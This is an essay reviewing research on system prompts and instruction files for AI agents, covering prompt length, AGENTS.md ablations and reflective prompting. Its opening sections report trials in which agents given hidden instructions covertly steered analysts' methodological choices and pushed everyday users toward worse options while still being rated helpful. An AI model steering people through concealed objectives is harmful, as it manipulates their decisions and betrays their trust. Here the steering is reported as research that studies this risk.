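A prompt can affect not only the quality of an agent's work, as in the Claude Code case, but also the decisions of the people who work with it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) to use Claude Code to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advice programme for farms.

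*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. The analysts had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per operating cost as the outcome, and between two statistical methods. They also had to decide whether to include all member farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. They then recommended that the cooperative either extend or discontinue the programme.

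KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which a coin flip determined which option an agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. In a hidden system prompt, the researchers told the agent to argue for its assigned option, but also to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

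On the four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent's preference had no effect. Participants who had already taken a position switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed. In 39 percent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent often had no existing opinion to overcome.

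The lean's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the four earlier leans alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent. It suggests that the hidden prompt influenced the conclusion mainly through choices about method, where few readers of the finished report would look for it.

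When participants justified their decisions, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

This case provides the strongest evidence here linking prompt text to an outcome, because each agent's side was assigned at random. But the trial involved only one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to the subject, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task had low stakes and little to do with values. She expects people to be harder to influence on questions that matter to them.

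The design also compares one lean with the other, not with a neutral agent. The 86 percent therefore measures how far people follow an agent instructed to argue for one side. An agent without such instructions may still favor a side. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, the agent without an assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 percent of its runs. Deleting the hidden lines would have replaced a random lean with the model's own and given every analyst an adviser with nearly the same preferences.

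Turner thinks a carefully written AGENTS.md file could counter this. The user would instruct the agent to state each choice openly and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The researchers similarly suggest that agents could give the best argument for every option or ask for the user's view first. The trial did not test either idea.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which one option was plainly better. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they made the odds of people preferring a worse option five to eight times higher. In the financial scenarios, 97.5 percent of the people who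 consulted a neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 87 percent for an adviser with only the hidden objective and 79 percent for one that also used established influence tactics. A company that judged its system prompt by user ratings alone would probably see a slight drop without learning the cause.

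## How much to write: the evidence for short and long prompts

Most of the repairs described so far added text to a prompt. In July 2026, however, Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Researchers who revise prompts automatically, on the other hand, have expanded one-line prompts into a page of advice and raised scores. These results are compatible because the deleted lines served a different purpose from the added ones.

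### The Claude Code cut

Anthropic had begun trimming earlier. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* counts 188 lines in the prompt before a September 2025 update and 169 after it. Anthropic softened several commands, for example changing "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" to a remark that concise answers are generally that short. But it expanded the safety rules for git, the tool that records a project's history, and banned irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asks for them.

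Before the larger cut, Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code and found that the system prompt, the user's requests and the skills (instructions the agent loads for particular jobs) often contradicted each other. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first.

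The rule on code comments shows how the prompt changed. The old version told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The new version tells it to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Both rules lead to the same result in a file without comments, but if every function in a file has a paragraph of explanation, the old rule produces code that doesn't fit. Anthropic had accepted such mistakes because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new rule depends on the model being able to judge what suits a file.

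In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explains how the team chose what to change. They had found instructions that were right about 90 percent of the time, but the model received them every time. One told Claude always to verify changes to a program's user interface, which is wasteful when someone wants a quick fix to one piece of text.

Anthropic describes six changes in its approach.

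| Earlier practice | Current practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | Judgement | The comment rule |
| Examples of how to use a tool | Tools whose settings explain themselves | A to-do list whose items can only be pending, in progress or completed |
| All instructions in the prompt from the start | Instructions that the agent loads when it needs them | Code review, now a separate skill |
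| The same instruction in several places | One simple tool description | Advice on using a tool, now only in that tool's description |
| Notes that users save in CLAUDE.md | Notes that Claude saves automatically | Facts relevant to the user's work |
| Plans in simple text files | Richer references | A test suite or a working mock-up of a page |

The third change moves instructions out of the system prompt instead of deleting them. Claude may still load them when a task involves code review, so the amount it reads may fall by less than 80 percent.

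"No measurable loss" also depends on what Anthropic measures. Wu told Willison that the team is not completely confident in any prompt edit. Its tests mainly check whether Claude completes well-defined coding tasks, and it is still building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The length limit that hurt Claude Code in April had also passed Anthropic's first tests. Anthropic uses the short prompt only for its newest models and still gives older ones the full text, so the cut is not evidence that short prompts suit every model.

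In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding tests and reduced the number of tokens by 41 to 66 percent. The advice covers cutting repeated instructions, examples and long tool descriptions together, so readers cannot tell from the figures which deletions helped.

A prompt line that corrects one model's habit can make the next model's answers worse. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* says that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to write more concisely by default and advises developers to revisit lines such as "be concise" when they switch to it. Those lines could make the new model's answers too short.

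### Tests of instruction files

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own prompts, while outside researchers have tested the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. The files averaged 641 words. Each agent attempted every task once with no file, once with a file its own software had generated, and once with the developers' file. Hidden tests determined whether the code worked. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

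| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

On average, machine-written files lowered the success rate by about 2 points and human-written files raised it by about 2. Either difference could be due to chance, but the 4-point gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be (p = 0.038). Costs rose for every model, by 23 percent on average with machine-written files.

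The agents acted on what the files said. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. But descriptions of the project's folders did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the machine-written files mostly repeated the project's existing documentation. When they deleted all the other documentation, the machine-written files raised success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the human-written ones.

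*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average near zero can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. Two later studies looked more closely at what the files change.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, three times per condition. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. Khatri examined the runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one task, the agent waited for a request to fail and then retried it, when it should have renewed the login token before it expired, and nothing in the project's context file would have corrected this mistake.

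One file did change how an agent worked. It contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With it, the average fell to 2.4, and the time per attempt fell from 45 to 34 minutes. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the main analysis, and it rests on five tasks, but the mechanism is plausible because an agent that isn't told a test suite is slow can find out only by running it.

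Instruction files can also do harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four newer agents a 278-word file of rules for financial and medical software. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex's fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Codex scored 100 percent with a file of similar length that contained no such rules, so length did not cause the drop.

The cause was apparently one rule, which required a unique key on any request that a program might send twice, such as a payment, so that the repeat would have no further effect. Another line told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. In all six projects where its score fell, Codex required a key that the task had not mentioned, and its code failed the hidden tests, which followed the task. A reviewer who cared about the rule might have preferred Codex's version. But the file also told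 agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and its author had not noticed the possible conflict.

General appeals to be more careful don't seem to help either. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on 541 requests, each in ten slightly different versions. One version might ask for at least 400 words and another for around 450. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9 percent of the original requests, but all ten versions of only 78.4 percent. Telling models to follow instructions better did not help, and the most effective remedy the researchers explored was to generate several replies and reject those that failed a check.

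### Software that writes longer prompts

The best evidence for detailed prompts comes from programs that revise prompts automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from a minimal prompt and improves it by trial and error. In one example, a system answers questions by searching twice, and a model writes the second query after the first search. That model's entire starting prompt is "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

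Suppose the question is about the population of Madeira, and the first search returns a page about one small parish. The model may search for the original question again. GEPA would then go through this loop.

1. It runs the system on a few training questions and records the queries, the reasoning and the results.
2. It scores each run and collects feedback in words, for example that the second search missed a necessary document.
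3. It gives the prompt, the records and the feedback to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. It runs the same few questions with the new prompt.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the new prompt and tests it on a separate set of questions. Otherwise it discards it.

The loop repeats until it has used up a fixed number of runs, and GEPA then returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set. To choose which prompt to revise each time, GEPA finds the prompts that did best on each question and picks one at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more questions. A prompt that has solved a rare kind of problem can therefore still be chosen, even if its average is mediocre.

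The final prompt for the second search fills most of a page. It tells the model that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and not to paraphrase the question. It also advises looking for the wider region when the first result covers only a parish, with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a sample query.

In tests with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues report an overall gain of 13 percent from GEPA, compared with 5.6 percent from MIPROv2, the best earlier program of this kind. The results show that the right details can help a lot. They are weaker evidence for length, because GEPA's long prompts differ from the starting prompts in content as well as size. Both models are also small or old by now, and a current model might search for the wider region without the instruction. GEPA also tests each revision as a whole, so it can keep useless lines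 that are part of a useful revision.

A prompt can easily lose the detail it has accumulated. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was learning to operate everyday apps and rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model solved 66.7 percent of the tasks. At the next step, it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its success rate fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it had reached without any notes.

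This is a single case, but it helps explain Zhang and colleagues' method. Their system stores its notes as a list of entries. After each task, one model draws lessons from the result and another adds or changes individual entries, so no step rewrites the whole text. They report average gains over other methods of 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial tasks.

Anthropic's staff made their cut by choosing which rules to delete and moving other instructions to places where the agent could still find them. The model in Zhang's example instead summarized its notes in less than 1 percent of their original length, and probably lost most of the specific lessons.

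### What a model cannot work out for itself

A line is most useful when it contains something the model could not have worked out or would have got wrong. Many of the lines Anthropic deleted were instructions to do what a capable model would have done anyway, or to do something that was sometimes wrong.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this with two coding conventions: how a web service writes its ID numbers and how it wraps the data it returns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol had to add code to a program whose six existing parts all followed the opposite conventions from the ones the researchers wanted in the new code.

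| Guidance | Runs that followed the new convention |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |

Greater general ability would not have helped here, because the code itself suggested the wrong answer. A rule worked as well in an instruction file as in the task description, succeeding 60 times out of 60 in each place in a separate experiment. Examples were less reliable. For the ID numbers, an example was enough for GPT-6 Sol in all 15 runs and for Claude in none.

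In the main experiment, 238 of the 240 runs passed the functional tests, including nearly all of those that used the wrong convention. Gloaguen and Khatri measured success with functional tests, so a file that made an agent follow a team's conventions perfectly could have shown no benefit in their studies. Their results are good evidence against expecting an ordinary instruction file to make an agent solve more problems, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes the agent solve them the way a team wants.

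Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit their files to requirements missing from the README, a project's general introduction. Anthropic similarly advises users to use most of a CLAUDE.md file for "gotchas", such as a convention of keeping all type definitions in one file, and to leave out whatever Claude can see in the project.

This boundary depends on the model and its surroundings. The old comment rule was useful for models that wrote bad comments. A description of a project's folders is redundant if good documentation exists, but may be valuable if there is none. Prompt writers can't always tell which lines a model still needs, but they can find out by removing lines.

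### Testing a line by deleting it

A developer can test a single line by ablation, which means removing it and comparing the results, as xAI and Anthropic did after their incidents. The test should include both tasks where the line ought to matter and ordinary tasks, because a line that helps with the first kind can do harm in the second. The score also has to measure what the line is meant to change, and a functional test, for example, can't measure whether code follows a naming rule.

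Suppose a developer tries this on 100 tasks, and the agent passes 70 with the line and 64 without it. Some or all of that 6-point difference may be chance, because language models do not produce the same answer every time, and another 100 tasks would give a somewhat different result. The developer can judge how much may be chance by looking at the tasks where the two versions disagree.

| Result | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
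|---|---|---|
| Passes both with and without the line | 58 | 232 |
| Passes only with the line | 12 | 48 |
| Passes only without the line | 6 | 24 |
| Fails both ways | 24 | 96 |
| Difference | 6 points | 6 points |
| 95 percent margin of error | ±8 points | ±4 points |

If *b* is the number of tasks that the agent passes only with the line, *c* the number that it passes only without it, and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

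√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

For 100 tasks this is √17.64 / 100, or 4.2 points, and the margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 14. If the line made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24 percent of the time. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the range is a gain of 2 to 10 points, and the developer can be fairly confident that the line helps.

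Khatri estimates that a comparison needs 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Most published comparisons are smaller than this. With his own 17 tasks, he would have missed even a 30-point effect 43 percent of the time. He concludes that adding tasks is better than repeating the same ones, because tasks differ so much in difficulty.

Costs are often easier to measure than success. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one section at a time from machine-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the instructions on testing, its success rate on 138 tasks fell from 68.1 to 66.7 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The cost per task fell by 21 percent, which probably wasn't chance (p = 0.023). On a second set of 300 tasks, success rose by 3 points, which could also be chance, and the cost fell by 16 percent. A developer could reasonably delete that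 section to save money, but wouldn't know whether deleting it had a small effect on quality.

Testing lines one by one can mislead. If two lines give the same instruction, deleting either one may change nothing, but deleting both hurts performance. Small losses can also go unnoticed. Ten lines that each add 1 point to the score would all look useless in a test of 400 tasks, but removing them together could lower the score by 10 points. The developer should therefore test the shortened prompt as a whole before using it.

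Rules against rare accidents need different treatment. If an agent without a rule against irreversible git commands would destroy someone's work in 1 of every 100 tasks on average, a test of 100 tasks would have a 37 percent chance of showing no accidents, and the rule would look unnecessary. The developer can construct test situations where the agent is likely to use such commands, or keep the rule without testing it, since a few extra words do far less harm than losing the work.

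## Prompts that lay out steps of reflection before the answer

People who write prompts for their own use rarely test a line by deleting it, even when the line is meant to make the model reason better. Three published prompts show what these users ask for. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, posted his prompt for mathematical work on decision theory. The writer Gwern Branwen shared versions of his for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*. Nottingham's prompt contains a line about Bayes' theorem.

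| What the model should do | Instruction | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | Translate a claim from English into mathematics, or back, to check that it has the intended meaning | Demski |
| Plan | Break complex proofs into manageable pieces | Demski |
| List alternatives | Try several formal versions of an informal idea | Demski |
| Argue the other side | Look for counterexamples, and question its own suggestions as rigorously as other people's | Demski |
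| Weigh evidence | Use Bayes' theorem in the chain of thought | Nottingham |
| Flag what is unsure | Separate fact from guesswork, with five terms from "unlikely" to "almost certain" | Branwen |
| Keep looking | "Don't settle for the first answer" | Branwen |

Some reflection steps, such as applying Bayes' theorem, are more demanding than they sound. Suppose a user asks whether a friend who hasn't replied for two days is angry. The model needs a starting probability of anger (say 10 percent) and the chance of two days' silence from a friend who is angry (say 80 percent) and from one who isn't (say 30 percent). The probability of anger is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 23 percent. This result is consistent with the three inputs, but the model has guessed all of them.

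None of the three authors reports testing these lines. Demski uses a separate prompt for each project. He usually asks Claude to draft it and then edits the draft, and he writes that he does "genuinely not know" whether his prompts help. Nottingham uses the prompt five to ten times a day for technical and personal questions and is very happy with the results, though this is better evidence that he likes the answers than that they are accurate.

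Branwen came closest to testing these prompts. He was wary because he had seen prompts do damage. One user had complained that Claude couldn't suggest even simple corrections to his blog posts, and the cause turned out to be an old ChatGPT prompt the user had pasted in. Branwen therefore had language models write and improve his prompts, then checked for obvious harm by asking for a very short story. When the early stories contained chatbot mannerisms such as "It was not X, but Y", he banned them in the prompt and tried again. He concluded that the prompts "don't not seem to work", and wished he had better benchmarks.

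Editing a prompt after each annoying reply is a sensible way to fix style, because the writer can see the fault and whether the edit removes it. This method works badly for an instruction that tells the model to look for counterexamples. A reply with a counterexample looks more careful, but a single reply can't show whether the instruction makes the model right more often.

### Why written steps can change the answer

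A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with several steps before it writes the first word of its answer. If it writes down an intermediate result first, it can use that result when it computes later tokens.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone has 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water and spills one litre while adding it to 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres? Mathstral-7B, a small model tuned for mathematics, wrote that the remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, and answered 15. Llama-3.1-8B started its reply with "16 liters". It then worked out the same two amounts and reached 15, but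 kept going and returned to 16. The correct steps came too late to influence its opening answer, which was already part of the input for everything it wrote afterwards.

A reflective instruction can therefore improve an answer only if the model carries it out before committing to that answer. Branwen asks for a short block at the top of complex replies that gives the scope, confidence and point of view. A model without a chain of thought would have to state its confidence before writing the answer. A reasoning model can work out the answer first, so the confidence it states can be based on that answer.

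The same mechanism can do harm, because once a model writes down a doubt, that doubt influences the rest of the reply even if it was unjustified.

### Metacognitive Prompting

In *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhao (2023) turned reflection into a fixed five-stage procedure. One of their tasks is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "go" in "The washing machine won't go unless it's plugged in" and "The day went well until I got your call".

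| Stage | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understand the word in both contexts | In one sentence a machine operates, in the other a day progresses |
| First judgment | Make a preliminary judgment | One use seems to be mechanical, the other about time passing |
| Critical evaluation | Assess that judgment critically, and reassess it if unsure | The contexts clearly separate the two meanings |
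| Decision | Confirm the answer and explain it | The meanings differ |
| Confidence | Rate confidence from 0 to 100 percent and explain the rating | 83 percent, because the contexts differ |

The user sends all five instructions in one message, and the model writes all five stages in one reply. Wang and Zhao wrote the response in the table by hand, including the 83 percent, as an example for models to imitate.

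The third stage comes closest to what psychologists mean by metacognition, because the model should reassess its judgment only if it is unsure. The rating in the fifth stage comes after the decision and mainly informs the reader, who still needs to know whether such ratings are accurate.

Wang and Zhao tested four models (Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on ten language tasks, with 600 examples each. One comparison prompt added "Let's think step by step", and another told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. The table gives averages over the four models for prompts without worked examples. The last two rows use an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found.

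| Task | Step by step | Plan first | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Does a word have the same meaning? | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Does a statement follow from a clinical note? | 67.1 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Which contract terms are unfair? | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Which topics does an EU law cover? | 29.9 | 31.8 | 35.6 |

Averaged over all ten tasks, prompts with the five stages scored 4.8 to 6.4 percent higher than step-by-step prompts, depending on the model. The gains were largest in legal tasks with many possible labels, perhaps because the model can find labels on a second look that it missed at first.

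These gains are less certain than their consistency suggests. Wang and Zhao report the best result after several rounds of experiments, which could favour the prompt they had worked on most. Some gains are also small, such as GPT-4's improvement of 1.6 points on the word-meaning task, or about ten questions out of 600. The five-stage prompt also makes the model write more, and the study did not test a prompt that asks for an equally long answer without reflection. The study tested the stages only together, so any one of them might be responsible for the gain or contribute nothing.

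Wang and Zhao read the wrong answers that were specific to metacognitive prompting and classified 68 percent of them as overthinking, mostly in easy tasks, and 32 percent as overcorrection, in which the model moved too far from a good first reading. In one case, the model had to compare "Excite the neurons" with a sentence about fireworks that excited everyone present. It first judged, correctly, that the meanings differ. In the critical stage, it decided that both sentences involve triggering a reaction, and it changed its answer with 90 percent confidence. Asking a model to criticise its judgment makes criticism more likely even when the judgment is correct.

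In medical and legal texts, the typical mistakes were misreading technical terms and misinterpreting statutes. Extra stages are unlikely to help with these, because a model that doesn't know what a term means can't work it out by thinking again.

### Think²: plan, monitor, evaluate

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) criticise Metacognitive Prompting for resting on intuition about how people introspect and for using tests that mostly require recall and basic comprehension. They argue that gains on such tests may reflect longer answers. Their prompt follows a cycle described by the psychologist Ann Brown. For a programming task, the model should first restate the task and outline a plan, then track its reasoning and check for errors as it works, and finally review the result against the tests it received.

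They compared this prompt with three others on two small open models. Llama-3-8B is an ordinary chat model, and Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Llama, step by step | Llama, Think² | Qwen, step by step | Qwen, Think² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.0 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 25.6 | 5.1 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
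| Writing short programs | 69.8 | 66.5 | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Finding and correcting errors | 75.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Questions with tempting false answers | 49.8 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Averaged over the six tests, Llama scored about 6 points lower with the cycle than with "step by step", and Qwen scored half a point lower. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the required phases distract a model that hasn't learned to reason at length. They also tried Wang and Zhao's five stages. On the school maths problems, Llama scored 6 points lower with these stages than with a prompt that asked for no reasoning, and Qwen scored 3 points lower. The competition maths results are weak evidence because a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply probably cut off many of Qwen's solutions.

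Volunteers from the researchers' own institute, all with at least some university education, compared 580 pairs of Qwen's answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Excluding ties, they judged the Think² answer more trustworthy in 84 percent of all comparisons and in 82 percent of comparisons with step-by-step answers.

The pairs came from the school maths and error-correction tests, where the two prompts differ in accuracy by less than one point, so the judges strongly preferred reasoning that was barely more often right. This may be partly because they were asked to look for explicit self-monitoring, which the Think² prompt tells the model to write. A user who judges a reflective prompt by how trustworthy the replies feel could easily overrate it.

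Elenjical and colleagues also report that their prompt tripled the rate at which the model corrected its own mistakes, from 16 percent (7 of 43) with the other prompts to 50 percent (12 of 24) with theirs. With step-by-step prompting alone, the model corrected 3 of 12. If step-by-step prompting and their prompt were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large between them about 28 percent of the time.

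### Letting the model choose when to reflect

A fixed procedure uses the same effort on every question. Elenjical and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the model first label each question FAST or SLOW. Only questions marked SLOW went through the full cycle. This raised Qwen's score for predicting a program's output by 2 points. But Llama's score for finding and correcting errors fell from 68 to 57 percent, because Llama classed many short, difficult questions as easy. The method requires the model to predict which questions it will get wrong, and those often look simple.

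In *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and Yao (2025) describe a system that chooses a language model's reasoning moves as it works through a question. They argue that a biology question may need recall and little depth, whereas a hard maths problem may need several parallel attempts that the model later combines. The system has seven moves, including reflecting, exploring another approach, splitting the problem and recalling knowledge. After each step, a small separate network uses the language model's internal state to choose which earlier steps to build on and which moves to apply. This network is trained on whether the final answers were right, while the language model stays unchanged.

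The reported results are better than those of earlier methods with fixed structures, which supports the idea that reflection helps more when it depends on the state of the problem. But a user can't reproduce the system with a prompt, because the timing of the reflection comes from training.

### What "think step by step" still adds

Step-by-step instructions have been studied for longer than more elaborate prompts. In 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems after reading a few worked examples with written reasoning. Others then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped, though often less. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this worked only in models above a certain size, which has been falling as developers train models to reason. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces how the technique moved from prompts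 into training. Galactica, a science model from 2022, had a marked section for working through problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learned to reason at length before replying.

Pushkin and colleagues measured how much the older prompts still help three models from 2024 on the same school maths problems. They placed the "step by step" sentence at the start of the model's reply.

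| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the test's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes answers first and reasons afterwards, but only about 2 for the models with more training in mathematical reasoning. Worked examples made both of those models worse. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples interfere with a model's own way of solving the problem by making it imitate someone else's style and format.

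Gains of this kind depend heavily on what they are measured against. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers. In 16 of them, the model could still reason in the supposedly direct answer. To measure the effect of this, they obtained direct answers in two ways. In the requested version, they asked for only the final answer. In the forced version, they also wrote the opening of the answer for the model and limited it to 16 more tokens.

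When asked for the answer alone, 29 open models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43 percent of maths questions. Most of these long answers contained reasoning, and on competition maths they were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for forced answers to the same questions. Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

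The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, which they ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths, the step-by-step instruction improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers and 2.7 points over requested ones. The model had reasoned anyway in many of the requested answers, 79 percent of which were long. If long answers are about as accurate as step-by-step answers and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, the expected gain over requested answers is

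(1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers = 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points

which is close to the measured 2.7. Written reasoning is therefore still valuable to a strong model, but asking for it adds little because the model mostly reasons without being asked. An ordinary user, who doesn't forbid working, probably gains even less. When the prompt said nothing about working, practically every answer to the school maths problems was long.

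This also helps explain why Llama-3-8B solved 81 percent of the school maths problems in Think² under the "standard" prompt, while the forced answers of the 29 open models were right only about 23 to 25 percent of the time. The standard prompt asked only that the last line contain the bare answer, so Llama almost certainly wrote out its working above it.

Prompt writers can also switch reasoning off by accident, because examples without reasoning seem to teach the model to leave it out. When Ariel and colleagues showed the models five solved problems with only the answers, the share of long replies fell from 44 to 4 percent, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

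The question is partly moot for the newest models. Three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their flagship models, so these models have no non-reasoning mode that a step-by-step instruction could improve.

### A place to think between actions

Agents learn new things while they work, so reasoning done before the reply can miss information they need. An airline's booking agent, for example, may discover only after looking up a ticket that a special refund rule applies. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool for such moments. Willison points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool itself takes no action. The model calls it with a thought, and the software records it. The only effect is that the thought is in the context when the model decides what to do next.

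Anthropic tested the tool on simulated customer service. In the airline version, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 37 to 57 percent when the tool came with a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without that prompt, the tool helped less, about as much as letting the model think before its reply. In the retail version, which has simpler rules, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3 to 81.2 percent. On a test of fixing software bugs, it added 1.6 percent on average.

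Much of the airline gain seems to have come from the examples, which showed the model what to think about. Anthropic didn't report a test of the same examples without the tool, so their separate effect is unknown. The tool didn't help when a task needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or when there were few rules to follow.

Anthropic has since added a note to its article recommending the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature has improved. As with "step by step", models are now trained to do most of what the prompt was meant to elicit.

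### What developers now advise

OpenAI has moved away from advising developers to prescribe reasoning steps. The Decoder reported that the company told users of its o-series models to avoid "think step by step" because the models already did so. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3, is now a legacy document. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers to describe the result they want and leave out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts that specify too much of the process can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

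OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes the amount of reasoning as a setting outside the prompt and recommends medium effort for new applications. Its sample prompts include instructions for the model to check its work against everything the user asked for before it finishes. One also includes the instruction "Do not second guess yourself", so that the model keeps working when a detail is unclear.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5 and its successors and in Opus 5.5. How much these models think depends on the effort setting and the difficulty of the request, and they may answer an easy question directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks for too long, the guide suggests telling the model to "choose an approach and commit to it" unless new information contradicts its reasoning. Branwen's "Don't settle for the first answer" is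 nearly the opposite instruction and could make the overthinking worse.

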